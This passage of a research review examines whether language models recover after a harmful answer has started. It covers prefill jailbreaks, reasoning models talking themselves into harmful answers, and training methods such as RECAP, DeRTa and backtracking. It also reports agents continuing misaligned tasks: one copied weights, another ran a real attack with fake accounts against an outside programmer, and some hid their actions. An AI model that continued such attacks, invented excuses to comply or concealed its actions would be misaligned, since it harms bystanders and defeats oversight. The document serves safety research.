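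Zhang and colleagues also suggest that training a model to be helpful works against recovery, because it rewards smooth continuations, while recovery requires an abrupt break in the middle of a response. Developers who sold prefilling as a feature had a commercial reason to favor smooth continuations. A customer who supplies an opening brace or the first line of a story wants the model to continue from there, and the feature would have been less reliable if the model readily overrode its prefixes. Some of the failure to recover may therefore be a side effect of behavior developers wanted. A model could in principle follow harmless prefixes and abandon harmful ones, but it would have to tell them apart in mid-sentence, and ordinary safety training gives it little practice at that.

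### The withdrawal of prefilling

That commercial interest has largely gone for Claude. Anthropic withdrew prefilling on 5 February 2026, when it launched Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Platform* (2026), the release notes for its developer service. Agno, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, describes the same cut-off across the cloud services that resell Claude in its notice *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

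The timing fits Anthropic's explanation that most customers no longer needed prefilling, though it doesn't rule out a safety motive as well. On 29 January, one week before the change, Anthropic moved structured outputs from testing to general release on several of its models. Structured outputs make a model's reply follow a fixed data format, which had been a main use of prefilling.

The server now rejects a prefilled request before the model writes anything, so the resulting error is neither a refusal by the model nor a recovery. Rejecting these requests prevents outsiders from using prefill to start a harmful answer, but it doesn't change how often the model starts one itself or how often it then continues.

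The change makes that rate harder for outsiders to learn, and Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4, the model in the published tests, for retirement on 15 June 2026. Some substitutes for the missing test are also misleading. After the change, Agno made its toolkit automatically add a user message whenever a conversation for one of the newer models ended with an assistant message. A researcher who sent a harmful prefix through such software might mistake the reply for a continuation, when the model had actually started a new turn with the harmful text as its previous answer. Safety training has its strongest effect at the start of a turn, so refusals there would be weak evidence of recovery mid-answer. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting only the marker that opens a new turn restored many refusals, which suggests that the difference is large.

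Recent systems complicate these tests in other ways. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that thinking is always on for that model, so a test could not reproduce the conditions in which Sonnet 4 failed even if prefilling were restored. The same page says that the model runs behind safety classifiers, which can decline a request and label the result a refusal. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that pass certain requests to a different model. An outside tester who sees a harmful answer stop, or never begin, has to find out whether the cause was the tested model, a classifier or a switch to another model. The distinction may not matter for a user's safety, but it is essential to any claim about what the model has learned.

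Anthropic evidently still tests its newer models with prefixes. Its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports "a few minor regressions in prefill and harmful-system-prompt susceptibility" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Both models came after Anthropic withdrew the commercial prefill feature, so the withdrawal did not by itself lead to steady improvement. Sonnet 5 did better on most other measures of alignment, including resistance to misuse, which suggests that susceptibility to prefixes can worsen while general behaviour improves. The word "minor" does not indicate the underlying rate of harmful continuations, and a small worsening would be good news overall only if that rate was very low to begin with.

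Later models don't always do better on ordinary requests either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Results on this measure, good or bad, mostly concern how responses begin, so they can't replace a prefix test.

The detailed evidence on unmodified models comes from systems that developers released between 2023 and 2025. It shows that a model can refuse nearly every harmful request and still continue nearly every harmful answer that someone else started. It doesn't show whether the leading models of late 2026 do the same. We can't assume they recover better because they are more capable, since gpt-oss was far more capable than Llama 2 and still failed within a sentence.

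### What a refusal phrase can miss

Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" takes little compute and is easy to repeat. It works well at the start of a response, where chat models refuse in predictable words, but it can fail in several ways in the middle of an answer. The table compares it with a judge that checks the whole continuation for harm.

| What the model does after the prefix | Refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens | Judge reading the whole continuation |
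|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once and stops | Recovery | Safe |
| Writes 200 harmful tokens, then refuses | No recovery | Probably harmful |
| Turns to safety advice without a stock phrase | No recovery | Safe |
| Becomes vague, or drifts off the subject | No recovery | Probably safe |
| Refuses, then resumes the harmful answer | Recovery | Harmful |

The third and fourth rows make the model look worse than it is. A model asked about self-harm might stop giving instructions and offer sympathy and a helpline instead. A keyword search would probably miss this, though it is a better recovery than a bare refusal. The last row makes the model look better than it is. Lyu and colleagues found that models also continue harmful text that appears late in a refusal, so a refusal in the first 50 tokens doesn't guarantee that the rest is safe.

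These errors help explain why the two kinds of result in the earlier table don't add up to 100%. Qi and colleagues' judge counted continuations as harmful a little over half the time, while Zhang and colleagues recorded refusals less than a tenth of the time. A refusal rate below 10% doesn't imply a harmful rate above 90%, because some continuations are neither. Both results could hold for one model if, say, 55% of its continuations were harmful, 8% contained a refusal and the remaining 37% were evasive, confused or too vague to be useful. This is only an illustration, since the studies used different harmful text and different depths.

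The short window is a separate problem. Suppose a model has a probability $q$ of starting a refusal in any stretch of 50 tokens, and that this probability stays the same throughout the answer. The chance that it refuses at some point in the next $n$ stretches is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Gemma-2-9B refused after 0.4% of the 500-token prefixes from AdvBench. If it wrote another 3,000 tokens, with an independent chance $q = 0.004$ of refusing in each 50-token stretch, it would refuse somewhere in about 21% of answers. With $q = 0.01$, it would do so in 45%. A refusal rate near zero in a single window is therefore compatible with a fair amount of late recovery.

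Testing at many depths partly answers this objection. Zhang and colleagues in effect tested a new window at each depth, and unmodified models still rarely refused as the prefixes grew longer, so there is no sign of a depth at which models suddenly start refusing. But the deeper windows still followed text written by GPT. In a real continuation, the model would by then be reading mostly its own words, which might contain more of the doubts and warnings that could lead to a refusal.

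The keyword test also misses any recovery after the first 50 tokens, so a model with a higher recovery rate can still write more harmful text. Suppose one model refuses within 50 tokens in 10% of cases and otherwise writes 3,000 harmful tokens, while another always stops after 80. The test would give the first model a recovery rate of 10% and the second a rate of zero, even though the first would write about 2,700 harmful tokens per answer on average and the second only 80. A fuller test would let each continuation run to its end, record where the model recovered, and have a judge assess the text it had added before that point.

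These tests score only what the model writes after the prefix, so a model passes if it is given 500 harmful tokens and refuses to add more. If the model had written those tokens itself for a user, they would make up about 14% of a typical harmful answer to a HEx-PHI request, and 2,500 tokens would make up about 68%. Chat services commonly show text as the model produces it, so the user would already have read everything before the refusal.

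## Reasoning models and agents that are already on a harmful course

A late refusal in a chat can't remove the text that the user has already read. Reasoning models can avoid this problem because their answer can still be safe after their chain of thought goes wrong. The problem is worse for an *agent*, a model that acts through software tools such as a command line or an email account, because it may have deleted files or sent messages by the time it changes course. A full recovery can then mean stopping, undoing the damage and telling someone about it.

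A reasoning model's prefix is an unfinished argument that could still end either way, while an agent's prefix is a record of actions and their results that may cover dozens of turns.

### Models that write their own excuses

Most prefix tests use harmful text that the tested model did not write. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied nine open-weight reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that write such text themselves. Developers had made them by training safety-trained models on mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95% of them, although the training material was harmless and the requests contained no attempt to trick the model.

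In many of these failures, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the request was harmful, then generated a reason to answer it anyway. One request was for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers. The model wrote that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request implied this. Other excuses were that the question was hypothetical, that answering might do some good, or that the act might be legal in another country.

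Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking*. They count an answer as a case of it when the answer is harmful and the chain of thought contains at least one such excuse. These cases made up 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so other causes must explain many of the failures. GPT-5 identified the excuses, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on 250 chains of thought.

The models could still recognise harmful requests. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought described the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked three of the models to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

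To explain the failures, Yong and Bach examined the internal activations of one model, s1.1-7B, and identified one pattern that tracks willingness to comply and another that tracks how harmful a request seems. Reasoning training had already shifted the model strongly towards compliance before it wrote its first word. Across 102 hand-checked cases, the model's excuse then raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered the perceived-harm score by an average of 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone, both scores hardly changed.

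They also artificially raised the perceived-harm signal just after an excuse, and the model refused more often, so a harmful answer was not inevitable at that point.

Yong and Bach repeated the training of s1.1-7B, adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the original 1,000 science and mathematics examples. The rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of reasoning ability on two benchmarks. When an attacker supplied an opening, the rate fell from 92.1% to 14.6%, although the added examples contained no such attacks.

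In about 37% of its safe responses, the retrained model still wrote an excuse before refusing. If that share holds for StrongREJECT, about 35% of all responses contained an excuse and ended safely, while at most 4.9% contained one and ended harmfully. The model would then have recovered after at least 88% of its excuses. This estimates recovery from prefixes the model wrote itself, which tests with borrowed text can't measure. But an excuse is a milder prefix than an answer that has begun to give instructions, so the model might recover less often from such an answer.

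### Training on flawed reasoning

The 50 safety examples started from ordinary harmful requests, but in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started training partway through bad reasoning.

The first experiment measured how easily one model's chain of thought could steer another. Other models continued from the first 200 words of reasoning that a small, poorly aligned model had written about each StrongREJECT request. The share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 95% to 77% for Qwen3-4B. Reasoning from a safer model raised the share for a 7-billion-parameter model from 36% to 64%.

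The RECAP training method uses reinforcement learning and starts the model's reasoning with a flawed opening on half of the safety-related prompts. For a harmful request, the opening is unsafe reasoning from a weakly aligned model. For a harmless request, it is reasoning from an overcautious model that leads towards a refusal, so the trained model can't succeed by refusing everything. The reward depends only on the final answer, and training updates the model only on the tokens it writes after the opening.

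Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts, 3,000 of them mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to StrongREJECT, with and without unsafe reasoning supplied, and a helpfulness score on the harmless questions in XSTest.

| Model | Training | Safe, no opening | Safe, unsafe opening | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
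| Llama, 8B | None added | 57.8 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| Llama, 8B | Ordinary | 96.8 | 79.2 | 78.0 |
| Llama, 8B | RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 91.9 |
| Qwen, 14B | None added | 68.7 | 49.2 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, 14B | Ordinary | 99.0 | 80.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen, 14B | RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 96.8 |

The two trained Qwen models score the same on ordinary requests, but when given an unsafe opening, one gives harmful answers about ten times as often as the other.

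Ordinary training also improved recovery considerably, without any supplied openings. The incentive argument can explain this, because the models gave many harmful answers at the start of training, so their own samples contained plenty of bad reasoning to correct.

The results also support the view that recovery is weak because harmful prefixes are rare in training. Once these prefixes were common, the models learned to recover even though training scored their answers the same way as before. Young's theory is also consistent with this, because the original models already recovered from nearly half of the openings. The training algorithm discards any prompt for which every sampled response fails, so a model that never recovered would have learned nothing from the flawed openings.

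The method worked only when the openings were flawed. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with no openings at all, presumably because it could earn the reward just by continuing that reasoning. Supplying an unsafe opening for every harmful request worked less well than supplying one for only some, because the model got no practice at starting its own reasoning safely.

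Several tests used openings unlike those in training:

- **A different author.** A Qwen model trained on openings from a small Llama model gave safe answers 99.7% of the time after openings from a Qwen model. Ordinary training achieved 80.2%.
- **No reasoning of its own.** When the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, the two RECAP models gave safe answers 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, against 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary training.
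- **Repeated openings.** The researchers let a model respond, then inserted the flawed reasoning again. After three rounds, RECAP's safety score was 97.4% and that of ordinary training was 69.7%.

These are large gains, but every opening was unsafe reasoning written by a language model and placed in the chain of thought. The model still began the visible answer itself, and safety training is usually strongest at that point. When the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought, the model could recover only at the start of the answer. The tests therefore show that RECAP keeps bad reasoning from reaching the answer, but not that the model would recover after starting a harmful answer.

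### From harmful openings to harmful actions

Whether an agent refuses can depend on the first words of its reply, as it does for a chat model. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that safety-aligned models refused harmful tasks less often after training on harmless agent tasks. Refusals returned when the researchers started the models' replies with words that steered them towards refusing. This helps when the user's request is harmful, but an agent can also take harmful actions during a legitimate task.

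Researchers may never see a model begin such actions in ordinary tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. This is reassuring about the start rate, but the test could not measure a continuation rate because there was no sabotage to observe.

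In a *misalignment-continuation evaluation*, the evaluator gives the model a record in which an agent has already taken misaligned actions, presents those actions as the model's own, and observes what the model does next. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used 500 synthetic records in which agents copied a model's weights without permission, sabotaged research or accessed data they weren't authorized to see. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the records, which were revised until Claude Sonnet 4 judged them realistic.

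The researchers cut each record just before one of its later misaligned messages and had the tested model write a single new message. Claude Sonnet 4 judged only that message. The message counted as continuing if it advanced the misaligned task, took covert or deceptive action, sought unnecessary resources or influence, or gained unauthorised access. It passed if the model refused or just returned to the user's legitimate task.

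By this standard, GPT-5.2 continued in about 6% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 24% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in 42%. These results are far better than those of gpt-oss, a model of the same generation, in chat prefix tests.

Part of the gap is probably because these records stopped between messages, so the model began a new turn. In Zhang and colleagues' chat tests, starting a new turn was enough to restore many refusals. The model could also pass by doing something harmless for one message, even if it would have resumed the misaligned task in the next. It may also behave better if it detects that someone else wrote the record.

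Wang and colleagues recount an earlier test of this kind, in which Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 generally continued once it believed it had begun copying its own weights to an outside computer. Anthropic described this as excessive deference to the user, in this case a past instance of the model, and noted that ordinary training did little to penalise it. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that training for helpfulness works against recovery in chat.

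### Resuming a real attack

*Deviant Machines* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute that gave researchers a real case to study. The institute ran 122 tests of models' hacking skills with internet access switched on. In ten of these runs, models took 19 actions that the institute had not authorized. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software project of a real person unconnected to the test. It used fake accounts to press the person to accept the code, but the person refused.

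Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used this record to test how models would continue the task. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code and corrected passages that wrongly described real people as simulated. Ten models then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access produced the results of their actions.

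The researchers also varied how clearly the summary showed that the target was a real outsider, adding between zero and 16 clarifications. They counted a model as continuing if it completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against that person. The ten models continued in 42% of the 2,250 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued, while Mythos 5 continued in every observed run, even with all 16 clarifications.

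Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three runs out of 25. So Mythos 5 could usually stop when told to, but the facts that should have led it to stop had no measurable effect.

The summary given to Mythos 5 described its own earlier actions, while the other nine models saw a summary of someone else's. Mythos 5 also continued most consistently. This could be because models find it harder to recover from their own harmful prefixes, or because Mythos 5 is more willing to attack.

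The institute ran a second test that helps distinguish starting an attack from continuing one. In 100 simulated exercises, the summary described many failed attempts at the task but no attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 then delivered malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Yet Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 both frequently continued the attack when they resumed the real record, so a model that almost never starts a particular kind of attack may still continue one.

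The two results are not fully comparable, because the continuation test counted preparation as well as delivery, while these figures count only delivery. Practical obstacles also matter. When GPT-5.5 held back in the simulated exercises, its reasoning mostly cited such obstacles rather than the harm, and in the real record Mythos 5 had already overcome several of them.

Mythos 5's reasoning was much like self-jailbreaking. It often concluded that its target was part of the exercise from evidence that did not support this. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 25 runs, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the target after every turn, and it answered that the target was simulated more often the further the attack had gone. But in 18 of those runs, a separate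 model judged that what Mythos 5 had seen since resuming was evidence against any link between the target and the exercise.

Anthropic found similar problems when it investigated other security incidents involving its models. It reported that Claude's reasoning was biased, disregarding or misreading evidence that it was on the real internet, and that Claude was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Unlike in Yong and Bach's tests, nobody had asked for anything harmful. In both settings, though, the model's reasoning included a false assumption that allowed it to continue.

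### Stopping without undoing or reporting

In the resumed attack, models that stopped typically left the earlier actions against the project's owner in place. Wang and colleagues separately recorded whether each new message acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about 48% of cases, Haiku 4.5 in 38% and Sonnet 4.5 in 17%, while most models did so in fewer than 10%. Sonnet 4.5 avoided continuing 76% of the time, so in at least 59% of all cases it dropped the misaligned task without acknowledging that the earlier actions were wrong.

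In such a case, a user who reads only the latest message would see an agent working normally and might not learn that it had copied data or damaged an experiment. An agent can also hide what it did. *Deviant Machines* recounts that during the July incident, after someone challenged an agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, documents cases in which the model hid that it had worked around restricted permissions or that it had access to a correct answer.

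On a continuation rate alone, an agent that took no further misaligned steps would get the same score whether it stayed silent, concealed what it had done, or reported it fully. It would be better to score separately whether the agent stopped, reversed what it could, and informed the user.

### Whether more reasoning or a newer model helps

More reasoning gives a model more chances to recover, but also more chances to justify continuing. Which happens seems to depend on training. Yong and Bach's models became far less safe after learning to reason about mathematics and code, and they cite earlier work in which preventing such models from reasoning made them substantially safer. Peng and colleagues' models, which were trained to correct bad reasoning, almost always reached a safe answer. Järviniemi and colleagues ran nearly all their models at the maximum reasoning setting, and many still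 continued the attack.

*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that two Qwen3 models lost a larger share of their performance under outside interference when they had longer to reason. The experiment used competition mathematics, so it shows that long reasoning can be fragile, but not what happens after a harmful prefix.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that a model's release date predicted its continuation rate better than its size did. Their clearest example is Haiku 4.5, which did much better than the larger Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic released the two only weeks apart, so the difference must come from their training rather than general progress over time.

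In the institute's simulated exercises, successive OpenAI models became more likely to deliver malicious code, with rates of 0% for GPT-5.5, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's rate rose from 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less in later models. Those later models also reasoned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

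The studies also differ too much for anyone to rank chat models, reasoning models and agents by how well they recover.

| Study | What the model receives | Where it resumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Part of a harmful answer | Mid-answer | gpt-oss: under 10% refusals after 25 tokens |
| Peng and colleagues | 200 words of unsafe reasoning | Mid-reasoning | 21% to 77% safe answers from five models before extra training |
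| Wang and colleagues | A record of misaligned actions | A new message | 6% to 42% continued, in the four models above |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | A summary of a real attack | A new turn, then up to 50 turns | 42% of runs continued |

How long a model is observed can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of a misaligned action in each turn, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such action in 50 turns is then about 95%. A model with GPT-5.2's result over a single message could therefore look almost safe in that test but be almost certain to fail in a 50-turn test. The true figure should be lower because real turns are not independent, and a model that has returned to its proper task will probably stay on it. To show whether reasoning or acting makes recovery easier, an experiment would have to give the same models the same harmful material in each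 position and follow them for equally long.

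## Experiments that train models to recover

In the RECAP experiments, models learned to abandon bad reasoning before the answer began. Other researchers have trained models to recover within the answer itself. They put harmful text into the training data and teach the model to follow it with a refusal, a command to delete the text, or a safer version of one passage, depending on the method.

Training normally raises the probability of every token in an example, so if the examples begin with harmful text, a model could learn to start harmful answers as well as stop them. Researchers avoid this by leaving the harmful beginning out of the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. The model still receives those tokens as context, but training doesn't directly make it more likely to write them.

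### Joining a harmful beginning to a refusal

Qi and colleagues built each training example from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut the answer off after $k$ tokens, even mid-sentence, and attached the refusal there.

The researchers used 256 of these triplets. Half the time they set $k$ to zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise they drew it at random from 1 to 100. One pass through the data therefore contains about 128 harmful prefixes spread over 100 depths, or only one or two at each depth. The loss combines these examples with harmless ones:

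$$\mathcal{L} = -0.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})\big] - 0.8\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term raises the probability of the refusal after the harmful prefix. The second term discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour, because $x'$ is a harmless instruction and $y'$ is the original model's answer to it. Qi and colleagues applied the method to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained for safety, and measured how often it continued harmful answers.

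| Harmful tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

A few hundred examples were enough to remove more than 90% of the harmful continuations. But all four depths tested were within the range used in training, and recovery trained this way can fail at greater depths.

The model also became safer when it wrote its own openings. Under varied sampling settings, its rate of harmful responses fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on a benchmark called MaliciousInstruct and from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI. Half the training examples were ordinary refusals, so these figures don't show whether the model started fewer harmful answers or recovered from more of them.

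### A chance to refuse at every token

Each of Qi and colleagues' examples switches from harmful text to a refusal only once. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, argue that one switch is too few. They first counted refusals in 800 responses to harmful requests they had disguised in various ways. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused within the first five tokens in 478 responses and later in only two. Some of the remaining 320 may have been harmless without containing a refusal. The model had written every opening itself, so unfamiliar text can't explain why it so rarely refused later.

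Their method, called DeRTa, adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(r \mid x, h_{<k}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log p(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

The first term resembles Qi and colleagues' method, except that $k$ can fall anywhere in the harmful answer. The second term trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position in that answer, so a 400-token answer provides 400 examples of switching to a refusal. This adds little computation because a language model already computes a prediction at every position during training.

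Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Mistral models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary instructions. They also trained versions with only one of the two terms. The table shows how often Llama-3-70B gave harmful answers in two of their six tests, and the average over all six. One of the two tests presents the request as text to complete, and the other makes it part of a programming task.

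| Training | Text completion | Programming task | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety examples | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70.6% |
| With harmful prefixes | 25.0% | 88.0% | 47.3% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 5.0% | 28.0% | 14.6% |
| With both | 4.0% | 21.5% | 8.8% |

Training on harmful prefixes alone helped a lot with text completion but not at all with the programming task, where the harm becomes apparent only after the model has written some code. Adding a second training term, which teaches the model to refuse at any position in a harmful response, helped with both. With this term, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal after the thirtieth token. Yuan and colleagues report that models trained with DeRTa almost always refused before giving any harmful steps.

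However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the second term also greatly increases the amount of refusal training. Part of the improvement could come from the model refusing more readily in general, and the method's false alarms, discussed below, suggest that this happened.

### Preference pairs and the reset token

Preference training can teach models to recover using pairs of responses in which one stops producing harmful content and the other doesn't. Xu and colleagues, who created the C2-Eval benchmark, generated 750,000 pairs to teach models to prefer stopping promptly. They reported that training Llama-2-Chat 7B and Qwen2 7B on these pairs improved recovery and resistance to jailbreaks without reducing general performance.

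Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to withdraw a harmful opening as well as turn back from it. They added a *reset token* to the vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software around the model returns only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

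The training examples come from pairs of a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$ to the same request. The researchers cut the unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged the resulting fragment $u$. This ensured that the fragment contained some sign of harm for the model to react to. The supervised loss is then:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{reset}, y^+ \mid x, u) - \log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

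Training computes no loss on the unsafe fragment, which appears only as context. Otherwise, the model would learn to treat a harmful opening followed by a reset and a safe answer as a normal way to respond, and it would start more harmful answers. Users would notice nothing while the resets worked, but they would see a harmful answer each time the model failed to reset.

After supervised training alone, Gemma-2-2B reset in 2.4% of its responses to 1,033 harmful requests, and Llama-3-8B in 0.2%. After a further stage of direct preference optimization, the rates rose to 60.6% and 49.9%.

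The form of the preference pairs helps to explain the jump. In each pair that encourages a reset, the worse response is the complete unsafe answer. The better one starts with the same fragment $u$, then resets and gives the safe answer. Direct preference optimization depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses, so the shared fragment cancels out. If $v$ is the rest of the unsafe answer, the difference is:

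$$\log p(u, \text{reset}, y^+ \mid x) - \log p(u, v \mid x) = \log p(\text{reset}, y^+ \mid x, u) - \log p(v \mid x, u)$$

The training signal therefore comes entirely from what the model does after the harmful beginning. An ordinary preference pair consists of a complete refusal and a complete harmful answer. The two usually differ from the first word, so the model can satisfy the preference by changing only its opening.

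The resets made both models safer than models trained on the same data without them.

| Training | Violations, Gemma-2-2B | Violations, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary supervised and preference | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Backtracking, supervised only | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Backtracking, supervised and preference | 6.1% | 1.5% |

These figures come from greedy decoding. With sampling at temperature 1, the ordinary Llama model's violation rate rose to 14.4%, while the backtracking model's reached only 2.8%. A compliant prefill led to harmful answers 85.0% of the time in the ordinary Llama model and 2.6% in the backtracking one. For Gemma, the rates were 50.4% and 11.6%. The backtracking Gemma model failed to reset in only 7.3% of these responses, so at least 4.3% were harmful despite a reset. The company running the model could prevent such cases by showing a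 fixed refusal after every reset.

Many of Llama's resets were probably unnecessary. The trained model reset half of its responses, although the ordinary version violated the policy in only 5.2% of its own. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues lowered the reset token's score by 20, which divides its odds by almost 500 million, the trained model's violation rate only doubled, to about 3%. If the model had been starting more harmful answers because it could withdraw them, the rate would probably have risen above the ordinary model's.

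The training pairs gave the model little reason to avoid unnecessary resets. The researchers tried to discourage them with pairs that penalised abandoning a safe opening and then writing an unsafe answer, but no pair penalised a reset from one safe answer to another.

On these harmful requests, resets delayed the first useful word by about a second on average and reduced the system's useful output by about 12%. Lowering the reset token's score by 5 removed most of this slowdown and kept safety at a similar level. A service that displays text as it is generated would also have to delay some of it, or users could read the harmful opening before a reset removed it.

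### Deleting only the harmful passage

A full reset discards a long, useful answer even if only one sentence is offensive. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to return to the start of the harmful passage, replace it and continue. The model marks the problem with a special token, copies out the harmful passage to identify it, then writes the replacement after a second token. Each safety policy can have its own tokens, so a user such as a medical researcher could switch off one kind of correction and keep the others.

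Gemma 2 27B generated the training data, 128,000 questions and answers in which the answer turns harmful at some point, with a safe replacement for each harmful passage. When given 100 answers that began helpfully and then turned toxic, Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases before this training and 9% after it. The rate fell from 61.0% to 5.7% on the harmful answers that Qi and colleagues had created from HEx-PHI.

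The paper also reports a 45% failure rate for a "reset" method on the 100 answers. That comparison is hard to interpret because the paper attributes the method to Qi and colleagues, whose training adds a refusal without deleting anything.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplified the correction by having the model name the type of violation and give the number of tokens to delete, so it no longer has to copy the harmful passage. This shortened each correction by about 73 tokens. To create the training data, the researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers from the model they were training. Each original answer then showed exactly how much to delete and how to continue.

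After supervised training on 300,000 such examples, the researchers used reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. A second language model, the critic, determined the reward.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Writes a harmful passage and keeps it | −1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
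| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |

These numbers determine how cautious the model should be. Suppose a passage is harmful with probability $p$ and the model always continues well after deleting it. The average reward is $p - 0.5(1-p)$ for deleting the passage and $(1-p) - p$ for keeping it. Deleting has the higher average reward when $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%, so the model is rewarded for deleting some passages that are more likely to be harmless than harmful.

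The researchers trained five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models and tested them on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of conversations with chatbots. In another version of the test, they inserted harmful text partway through the answer.

| Training | Harmful, no inserted text | Harmful, inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
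| Supervised backtracking | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Supervised backtracking, then reinforcement learning | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Supervised training was enough when someone else had inserted the harmful text, as in the training examples. But it left many harmful answers that the models wrote themselves, and reinforcement learning on the models' own output removed nearly all of those. A good result on supplied prefixes may therefore be weak evidence that a model will recover from harmful answers it begins itself.

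As in the RECAP experiments, reinforcement learning had many bad starts to learn from, because the original models gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the requests. Deletion also means that a bad start doesn't determine the final score, because the critic judges only the text that remains. In Young's terms, the harm horizon no longer comes at the opening.

However, the reward does little to prevent harmful starts, because a well-corrected answer gets the same reward as one that was safe throughout. Blocking the deletion commands in one trained model raised its rate of harmful answers from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the model with ordinary instruction training. If blocking the commands didn't otherwise change what the model wrote, the model had been correcting about 17 of every 18 harmful answers it began. That is strong recovery from on-policy prefixes, but the protection depends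 on software that carries out the deletions.

Training each model took about 800 GPU hours, more than two-thirds of them for reinforcement learning. Even with a weaker critic that was right 82% of the time, the trained models gave harmful answers to only 2% to 4% of the LMSYS requests.

### Moving further from the base model

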